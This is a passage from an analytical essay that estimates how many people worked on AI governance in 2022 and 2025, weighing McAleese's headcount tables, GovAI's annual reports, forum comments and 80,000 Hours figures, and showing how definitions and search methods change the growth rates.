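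However, an organization's legal status is a poor guide to where its staff live. Rethink Priorities has had staff in 15 countries, all working remotely, and around the end of 2022 it advertised every opening as remote. Rethink Priorities (2022) listed four new AI governance staff that year. One had come from CSET and was studying at Georgetown University in Washington, another had worked in the US Senate and the White House, a third had coordinated cyber policy for Singapore's government, and the fourth was a programmer who had studied in Sweden. Any of them could have moved or stayed where they were when they took the job. Epoch AI was also fully remote, and some Future of Life Institute researchers have held the title "EU Fellow".

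Even an organisation with a clear home, such as GovAI, can have staff elsewhere. GovAI gained more freedom in hiring when it left Oxford University in 2021. Its job advertisement *Research Scholar (General)* describes it as a hybrid organisation based in Oxford, and according to another advertisement, *Visiting Position*, its staff live in Britain, the United States and the European Union. So a few of the ten people in its row may have lived abroad in 2022.

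GovAI also brought people to Oxford temporarily. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) records 12 seasonal fellows in 2022, each there for three months. Together they provided about 3 FTE in Oxford, but a census based on permanent addresses might have counted many of them in other countries.

People didn't always work on the policy of the country they lived in. GovAI, for example, commented on American chip export controls, and its director travelled to Washington to meet policymakers. In early 2023 it ran an eight-week trial course for people working or hoping to work in US policy. In early 2024 it still had no permanent team in Washington but hoped to hire one or two researchers there. A count of people trying to influence American policy would therefore include some of the 32 in the British row.

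### Who was working in Washington?

McAleese's table probably misses more people in Washington than in any other English-speaking hub, because CSET is the only Washington organisation with its own row. One participant in the LessWrong discussion gave a rare account of people working elsewhere in the city. After about a year and a half there, this person knew 10 to 20 people "decently well" who worked on AI policy full time or whose main motive was to improve it, and had met perhaps 100 more once or twice. Most of them had worked on the subject since before 2022, in ordinary-looking jobs at think tanks and in government.

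If "most" means more than half, at least 55 or 60 people in one person's circle were already working on AI policy before 2022. That is about twice McAleese's figure for all organizations headquartered in the United States.

The figure of 100 is loose because one or two meetings rarely show how much of their week someone spends on AI. The figure of 10 to 20 is firmer because the commenter knew these people well, though some of them may have been CSET staff whom McAleese had already counted. The account dates from about seven months after ChatGPT's release, so a minority of the people in it could have been newcomers.

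The commenter was answering a question about whether anyone was working behind the scenes, and knew of meetups but no secret projects or powerful coordinating groups. Few of the people in this circle spent time on LessWrong, although many read related opinions on Twitter. An estimate of the field's size based on LessWrong would have missed most of them.

People in Washington also tended to put the probability of extinction from AI lower, at 0.5% to 10% according to one reply, while estimates of 30% or more were common on LessWrong. They therefore gave more weight to policies that would do good even if AI never came close to causing extinction. The commenter cited as successes the CHIPS Act and the export controls, which limited China's supply of AI chips and might later make it easier for the US government to oversee how companies use them.

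A commenter in a separate discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum had the impression that there were "almost no people working in DC" whose job was to think about AI policy and existential risk together, and that people instead took jobs that would make them influential in government, hoping to steer the debate later. The commenter considered this one of the movement's worst mistakes, but wasn't confident that the description was right.

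The two commenters used different definitions. The estimate of 10 to 20 people includes anyone who worked full time on AI policy of any kind, as well as anyone with the right motive, whatever their duties. The bleaker comment covers only people whose employers paid them to work on existential risk. An official who fears advanced AI and drafts export controls would be among the 10 to 20, but would not meet the stricter definition because the controls' stated purpose is to protect national security.

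A reply to the bleaker comment explained that so few jobs would meet its standard because governments don't advertise posts in preventing extinction, and people below the top can seldom write their own job descriptions. The person who replied thought the strategy could still work, because officials in related jobs would be well placed to join new government groups on AI. But the strategy required them to keep thinking about which policies would prevent a catastrophe, and many might never do so.

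Estimates for Washington vary widely depending on how people are counted. Counting by official duties gives a number close to zero, while counting by topic could easily give more than 50. Counting by motive, as Clarke did, gives a number in between, and the best available clue to that number is the 10 to 20 close acquaintances.

Few people in the field seem to have dealt with Congress directly. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes a trip to Washington in May and June 2023 on behalf of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The writer reports consulting 10 to 20 people in AI governance before leaving. The vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff, and a few had done so only on other subjects. This doesn't contradict the LessWrong account of people in think tanks and government jobs, since some of the people consulted may have lived far from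 Washington.

### The think tanks that arrived in 2023

By the autumn of 2023, advocates had become easier to find. Matsakis (2023) reported in the Semafor article *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded groups had appeared in recent months, most with links to effective altruism.

Eric Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth company, had co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation and was funding it himself. Another entrepreneur, Daniel Colson, had launched the AI Policy Institute in August with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. The institute had already met with two dozen lawmakers and planned to start formal lobbying. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy began publishing in late September. Its money came from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance.

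Established organisations were also doing more. The Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist. A person familiar with the matter told Matsakis that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was coordinating with the Center for a New American Security, a prominent think tank that had also received Open Philanthropy money.

Matsakis gave no staff numbers, and new organisations don't necessarily mean many new people. Rethink Priorities already had eight people working on AI governance in 2022, so the institute it funded may have employed some of the same staff. Other new organisations were tiny. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the AI Policy Institute at one full-time equivalent. If it was about that small in 2023, a single person could account for one of the new names in the article and perhaps most of those meetings with lawmakers.

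The 2025 table has no row for Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy or the Center for a New American Security. The people working in Washington were therefore still hard to count three years after the first attempt, even for someone writing in English about groups that had been in the news.

### Brussels and China

Some people in the field worked on EU policy in 2022. Several organisations connected to effective altruism had sent the Commission feedback on the AI Act, and The Future Society did much of its work in Europe. Clarke's field-building list included a Swiss existential-risk initiative. But none of the estimates includes a figure for Brussels, and the number depends heavily on whether it includes the Commission officials who wrote the Act. A count limited to people motivated by catastrophic risk would probably exclude nearly all of those officials.

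At least two Chinese organisations also existed by the end of 2022. Concordia AI started in 2020 and the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence in 2022, both in Beijing. Neither appears in McAleese's 2022 table, though both are in his 2025 one.

The 2025 figures allow a rough guess at how many people the earlier table missed. When McAleese modelled the growth of technical safety organisations in 2022, he assumed that each had grown in a straight line from zero staff in its founding year. Applying his assumption here gives:

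staff in 2022 ≈ staff in 2025 × (2022 − founding year) ÷ (2025 − founding year)

| Organisation | Founded | Staff in 2025 (FTE) | Implied staff in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | 2014 | 18 | 13.1 |
| Concordia AI | 2020 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Simon Institute (Geneva) | 2021 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence | 2022 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | | 48 | 18.8 |

Adding 19 people would raise McAleese's total from 86 to 105. Most of the 19 worked at The Future Society, but few of its staff were longtermists and some worked on American policy. Without The Future Society, the addition is about six people.

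The straight line is also crude. It puts an organisation's staff at zero in its first year, which is too low, and it overstates the 2022 figure for any organisation that hired most of its staff after ChatGPT. The 2025 numbers are themselves guesses. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people he had listed there did relevant work, and McAleese accepted that he may have overestimated the numbers at some organisations.

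The formula also can't account for organisations that neither table lists, and China probably has more of these than Britain. McAleese relied mainly on English-language sources in 2022, including the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar. China blocks Google's services, and a researcher who publishes in Chinese has little reason to choose an English tag. Hilton's AI Watch estimate had a similar weakness, because volunteers could add only organisations they had heard of.

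McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations for the 2025 count and then visited their websites himself. A technical safety researcher still found many Chinese groups missing from the technical list, including some that explicitly called their work AI safety, and recommended looking next at Chinese research institutes.

Searching in Chinese would raise another problem, because "AI safety" can refer to very different work. In October 2023, as Matsakis noted, Chinese authorities published a draft on the safety risks of AI models. Under the draft, companies would have to sample 4,000 random items from each training dataset and reject the whole dataset if more than 5% contained "illegal and negative information". The people who enforce such a rule work on AI governance, but much of what they do is censorship. Including them could make China's workforce look larger than Britain's and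 the United States' combined, while a strict count of people trying to prevent a catastrophe might have included only a handful in 2022.

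## Growth after ChatGPT

McAleese counted the field again in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. He found 489 full-time equivalents (FTE) at 45 organisations in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, compared with 86 FTE in September 2022. Another version of his analysis lists 500 FTE at 49 organisations. He put technical safety research at about 600 FTE, so non-technical work had grown from a quarter of the field to almost half.

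The two counts imply that the non-technical field grew by 78% a year, but they weren't equally thorough. McAleese searched much harder the second time, using Google and the AI research tool Gemini Deep Research. He still estimated staff numbers by checking team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output, and then making what he called "an intuitive guess".

### Where the extra 403 came from

Matching McAleese's two tables row by row shows how much of the rise came from growth and how much from a longer list. He didn't publish this breakdown himself.

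| Source of the change | FTE |
|---|---|
| Growth at the 12 organisations in both tables | +90 |
| 20 organisations that McAleese dates to 2023 or later | +195 |
| 13 older organisations missing from the 2022 table | +128 |
| "Other" row, which the 2025 table doesn't have | −10 |
| Total | +403 |

The 13 older organisations account for about a third of the apparent rise. The largest are The Future Society (18 FTE), the AI Objectives Institute (16), and the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now Institute (15 each). All of them existed when McAleese made his first count.

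The 128 is the number of people these organisations employed in 2025, so not all of them were people McAleese had overlooked. Three of the 13 organisations started in 2022, and others surely hired after ChatGPT came out. Assuming again that each organisation grew in a straight line from zero in its founding year, the 13 had about 53 staff in 2022 and added the other 75 later. Between a tenth and a third of the rise of 403 therefore comes from his wider search.

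### The 12 organisations in both tables

The 12 organisations grew from 76 FTE to 166, about 30% a year. A few of them accounted for most of the growth.

| Organisation | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 10 | 40 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 4 | 25 |
| Epoch AI | 4 | 20 |
| CSET | 10 | 20 |
| Open Philanthropy | 5 | 15 |
| Future of Life Institute | 4 | 10 |
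| Rethink Priorities | 8 | 5 |
| Five others, all unchanged | 31 | 31 |

The increase at the Leverhulme Centre is mostly an error. If only a quarter of its 25 people did relevant work, as the researcher there guessed, the centre grew from four people to about six. With that correction, the 12 organisations had 147 FTE in 2025, and their growth falls to about 25% a year.

The researcher expected the same problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Counting only a quarter of its staff as well would take another 11 people off the total of 489.

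GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 40 full-time staff at the end of the year, the same as McAleese's figure for GovAI, but this includes recruiters, executive assistants and an office manager. The research team had 17 people, up from 11 a year earlier. McAleese's 2022 table counted researchers, so 17 is the better comparison with the earlier 10. Using 17 and keeping the Leverhulme correction gives 124 FTE and growth of only 18% a year. If the 17 leaves out some visiting scholars, the true rate is a little higher.

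The unchanged rows, by contrast, may understate growth. McAleese gave OpenAI and DeepMind ten governance staff each in both years, although OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. Its policy and governance staff are unlikely to have stayed the same size while it was negotiating with governments around the world. These were already two of his least certain estimates in 2022, and he may have carried them over. Anthropic also has governance staff but has no row in the non-technical table.

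The count for Rethink Priorities fell, but the 2025 table omits the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which began as Rethink Priorities' AI governance and strategy team. Any staff who moved to the institute are therefore no longer counted, even though they stayed in the field.

### New employers, many of them governments

Governments employ 85 of the 195 people at organisations dated 2023 or later. McAleese's figures are 50 for the European AI Office, 25 for the UK AI Security Institute and ten for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. Britain launched its institute in 2023, the year it hosted the first global summit on AI safety.

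All three figures are round, and for the British one McAleese had to decide himself which of the institute's staff to count as governance. He listed another 50 in his technical table, under evaluations (tests of what AI models can do). Moving ten people between the tables would change the institute's governance count by 40%.

It is especially hard to decide who at the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, belongs in a count of people governing catastrophic AI risk. Work on the code of practice for general-purpose AI with "systemic risk" clearly belongs. The code tells companies how they can meet their duties under the Act, and GovAI's Markus Anderljung helped to draft it as a vice-chair. But some of the 50 people may work on matters unrelated to catastrophe.

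It's also unclear how many of these jobs exist because of ChatGPT. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and Europe would have needed officials to enforce it anyway. The British and American institutes are easier to attribute to the alarm of 2023. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, wrote in his review of that year that policymakers "have, quite abruptly, awakened" to AI's possible effects.

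Another 46 of the 195 work at organisations that McAleese labels as advocacy, led by PauseAI with 20 and ControlAI with ten. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute dates from 2000 but counts as new here because McAleese records its technical research as ending in 2024 and lists its advocacy work separately from that year, with five people. Some of those five may have come from its research side.

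Officials and advocates make up 131 of the 195, or two-thirds. McAleese's 2022 table left out officials and most advocates, so it would have missed most of these people even if their employers had already existed. The other 64 work at places more like those in the table, such as SaferAI in France (14) and the Safe AI Forum (8).

The growth rate therefore depends on what is being compared:

| Comparison | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
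|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's two totals | 86 | 489 | 78% |
| All 45 organisations, with the 13 missing ones estimated for 2022 | 129 | 489 | 56% |
| The same, without government bodies or advocacy groups missing from the 2022 table | 116 | 335 | 42% |
| The 12 organisations in both tables | 76 | 166 | 30% |
| The 12, with the Leverhulme Centre corrected | 76 | 147 | 25% |

The second row best measures how much the whole field grew, because it includes new employers, which are a real part of growth. It implies that the field nearly quadrupled in three years. The last row best measures the growth of the established organisations, which roughly doubled. The first row mixes growth with the effect of McAleese's longer list.

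### When the growth happened

McAleese's chart of non-technical staff rises faster from around 2023, though he found that a straight line fits 2010 to 2025 well. He had no staff figures for most past years, so he assumed that every organisation had always been the size it was in 2025, which is a serious weakness. The chart therefore shows GovAI with 40 people from 2018 and DeepMind with ten governance staff from 2010.

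On this assumption, the field already had 294 people in 2022, more than three times McAleese's count for that year. The equivalent chart for technical research shows about 50 people in 2015. A reader who had been around then objected that they would have guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation grew steadily from one person.

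The assumption also hides recent growth because it counts people hired after ChatGPT in the year their employer started. An increase from 294 to 489 in three years is only 18% a year. One LessWrong reader concluded from the charts that governance was growing more slowly than technical research, even over the last three years. McAleese's headline totals show the opposite, with technical research doubling since 2022 and non-technical work growing fivefold.

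He also described the non-technical trend as growth of about 30% a year. A straight line can't have a constant percentage growth rate, but compound growth from ten people in 2010 to 500 in 2025 would be about 30% a year. If he calculated it that way, the figure depends on the ten people counted at DeepMind in 2010, who almost certainly weren't there. Its agreement with the 30% for the 12 organisations is a coincidence.

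McAleese's chart can show when new employers appeared. The organisations he dates to 2018 through 2022 now employ an average of 36 people per founding year, compared with 92 for those from 2023 and 2024. He lists six organisations from 2021 and 2022 and 18 from the next two years. Some of the difference may come from older organisations that closed before he made his list, since the non-technical table contains no closures. Still, a threefold increase is large, and it fits the timing of ChatGPT. The chart seems to flatten in 2025, but McAleese explained that he counted only organisations founded up to September.

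Nobody made a good measurement of the field between the two counts. The best-known estimate dated 2023 is the figure of 400 people that Hilton explained that January, and it describes the field in late 2022. In March 2024 Vaipan, an Effective Altruism Forum user, asked whether anyone had redone the calculation, since so many new organisations had appeared. McAleese replied by extrapolating from his 2022 total of 400 at 28% a year, the growth rate his old model gave for technical researchers, which comes to about 580 people for technical and governance work combined. He suspected that the real number was much higher, because academic work on safety had probably grown faster than the new nonprofits.

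That 28% growth rate was a good forecast for established governance organisations. Applied to the 76 people at the 12 organisations, it gives 159 for September 2025, close to the 166 McAleese counted. It was a poor forecast for the field as a whole, because a trend fitted to existing organisations could not have predicted a new European AI Office with 50 people.

### What GovAI's own records show

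GovAI publishes yearly staff totals, so its growth can be measured without McAleese's guesses. It had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024 and 30 at the end, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). A year later it had 40, and six more people were due to join in January 2026. Its staff grew by 50% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, both faster than the average for the 12 organisations.

Some of those jobs involved work that people elsewhere had already been doing. GovAI's operations team more than doubled in 2024, partly because GovAI was leaving Effective Ventures, the charity that had handled its administration, including payroll and contracts.

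GovAI's research also became broader. In 2023 it hired its first staff researcher on how automation affects jobs. By 2025 it was measuring how much of companies' work language models could do, testing AI tools on legal tasks in a randomised trial, and comparing the cost of data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. This is useful research on AI policy, but most of it is only distantly related to extinction or loss of control. A strict count by topic would have included nearly all of GovAI's researchers in 2022 and a smaller share in 2025.

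Its three-month fellowships grew faster than its permanent staff:

| Year | Fellows | Approximate FTE | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 3 | – |
| 2023 | 24 | 6 | 670 |
| 2024 | 36 | 9 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 81 | 20 | 18,000 |

(GovAI also gives 74 as the number of fellows in 2025, which would lower the FTE to about 18.)

The applications column gives the most dramatic sign of interest in the field, but little information about how many people worked in it. GovAI received 28 applications per place in 2023 and 269 per place in 2024. The surge came more than a year after ChatGPT's release and included more people who were mid-career or later and wanted to move from neighbouring fields. Chatbots may also have made applications quicker to write. Even so, the number of people who wanted to work on AI governance rose far faster than the number of places.

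The fellows matter more for the headcount. GovAI found that about 60% of its alumni had settled into a longer-term role in AI governance a year after finishing. If the same share of the 2025 fellows do so, that single programme will have added about 49 people, a tenth of McAleese's total. By 2026, several hundred people a year were finishing governance and policy fellowships, so either the field was growing quickly or many of them would not find a longer-term role in it.

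Spending rose too, from $6.07 million in 2024 to $11.9 million in 2025. About 60% went on staff costs, including the fellows, in both years. The 2025 total includes fitting out a new London office, so it slightly overstates the growth.

One organisation can't represent the whole field, particularly one that funders liked and that had spent years preparing for this moment, but there are scattered signs of similar growth elsewhere. For example, Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year.

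### Scholars who chose the label "AI governance"

McAleese also repeated his 2022 Google Scholar search in 2025. He found more than 300 people with the "AI governance" tag on their profiles, up from 45. That is growth of at least 88% a year, well above every rate for organisations in the table except the first.

I give this search less weight than the staff figures. ChatGPT gave academics in law, business and public administration a good reason to choose this tag, and someone who has studied data protection for 20 years can quickly add it to their profile. The search is good evidence that more academics were interested in governing AI, but it doesn't show whether more of them worried about catastrophe.

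The search could have helped count people outside the listed organisations. In 2022, about eight of the 45 scholars were outside them, and the same share of 300 would be about 53. The 2025 table has no "Other" row, although McAleese said he might add one after readers pointed out how many people the table missed. Adding 53 would raise the total from 489 to 542. This assumes that the newer scholars resemble those from 2022, which they probably don't.

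### "A few thousand people"

The largest current estimate is that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can compete with humans at almost all mental work). It comes from *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, which Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote for 80,000 Hours in February 2026. The estimate includes technical researchers, and 80,000 Hours doesn't give a separate figure for governance.

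Qureshi starts from McAleese's total of 1,100 and treats it as a probable undercount, because it covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. Qureshi gives no calculation for getting from 1,100 to a few thousand. In a footnote to the passage, Qureshi adds that other serious problems, such as factory farming, are even more neglected.

80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* repeats the estimate and adds that some of these people work on risks other than power-seeking AI. It also gives 80,000 Hours' 2022 estimate as 300 people, without mentioning the increase to 400 that December. The apparent tenfold growth from 300 to "a few thousand" is again partly due to a change of definition, because Hilton counted only people working directly on preventing an existential catastrophe, while the newer estimate covers "major AI risks".

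The argument about branding closely resembles a criticism McAleese had already received. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical safety group at Berkeley, told him that he was measuring the number of people at AI safety organisations. Many people who work on safety, especially in universities, don't use the label or belong to such an organisation. The researcher expected them to outnumber the staff of safety organisations who do other work. McAleese had also counted only ten people at the researcher's own centre, where the researcher estimated 18. McAleese agreed that his total was only a proxy for the size of the field.

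This criticism is stronger for technical research than for governance. McAleese's non-technical table already includes the European AI Office and three institutes that do not present themselves mainly as safety organisations: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. For governance, the more serious problem is that he left some employers out altogether.

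GovAI's alumni offer a rough way to test this. In its reports for 2024 and 2025, GovAI names 12 employers that recent fellows had joined, if a government department and the AI institute inside it count as one. Seven have a row in McAleese's non-technical table. The other five are RAND, Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Law and AI. If the table covers seven-twelfths of the field's workers as well as seven-twelfths of these employers, the true total is:

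489 × 12 ÷ 7 ≈ 838 people

The calculation is crude, because GovAI presumably picked employers that would impress its readers, and the employers missing from McAleese's list may have fewer relevant staff than those on it. But a LessWrong reader reached a similar conclusion after noticing that McAleese's new estimates for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, which suggested that he kept finding people he had missed. If the pattern continued, the true number would be 50% to 100% higher than the current count. Applying that correction to governance gives about 730 to 980 people, though the reader was discussing technical research, and McAleese pointed out that some of the revision came from his assumption of constant staff numbers.

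So "a few thousand" is plausible for AI safety as a whole, and fewer than 1,000 of those people could work on governance. Only a much looser definition would put a few thousand people in governance alone. Including university programmes on "responsible AI", as the Berkeley researcher thought McAleese should perhaps do, would add many people, and so would including the social scientists who now write about AI policy.

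Todd has given a little more support for the larger number. From knowing the organisations, he was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, worked on misalignment. He thought many of the other main risks got less attention. He also said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, but these remain unpublished.

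The other counts from 2026 cover only parts of the field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on safety at the companies building generative AI might fit on one transatlantic flight. McAleese's technical table, which lists 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, is consistent with that, though readers thought some of his company figures were too low. Neither number is much help in estimating governance staff. A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving put the number of people making grants in AI safety, including technical work, at 30 to 60 worldwide. In late April 2026, someone reviewing the field's hiring needs was still asking for a reliable count of full-time AI safety workers and had found none better than Hilton's.
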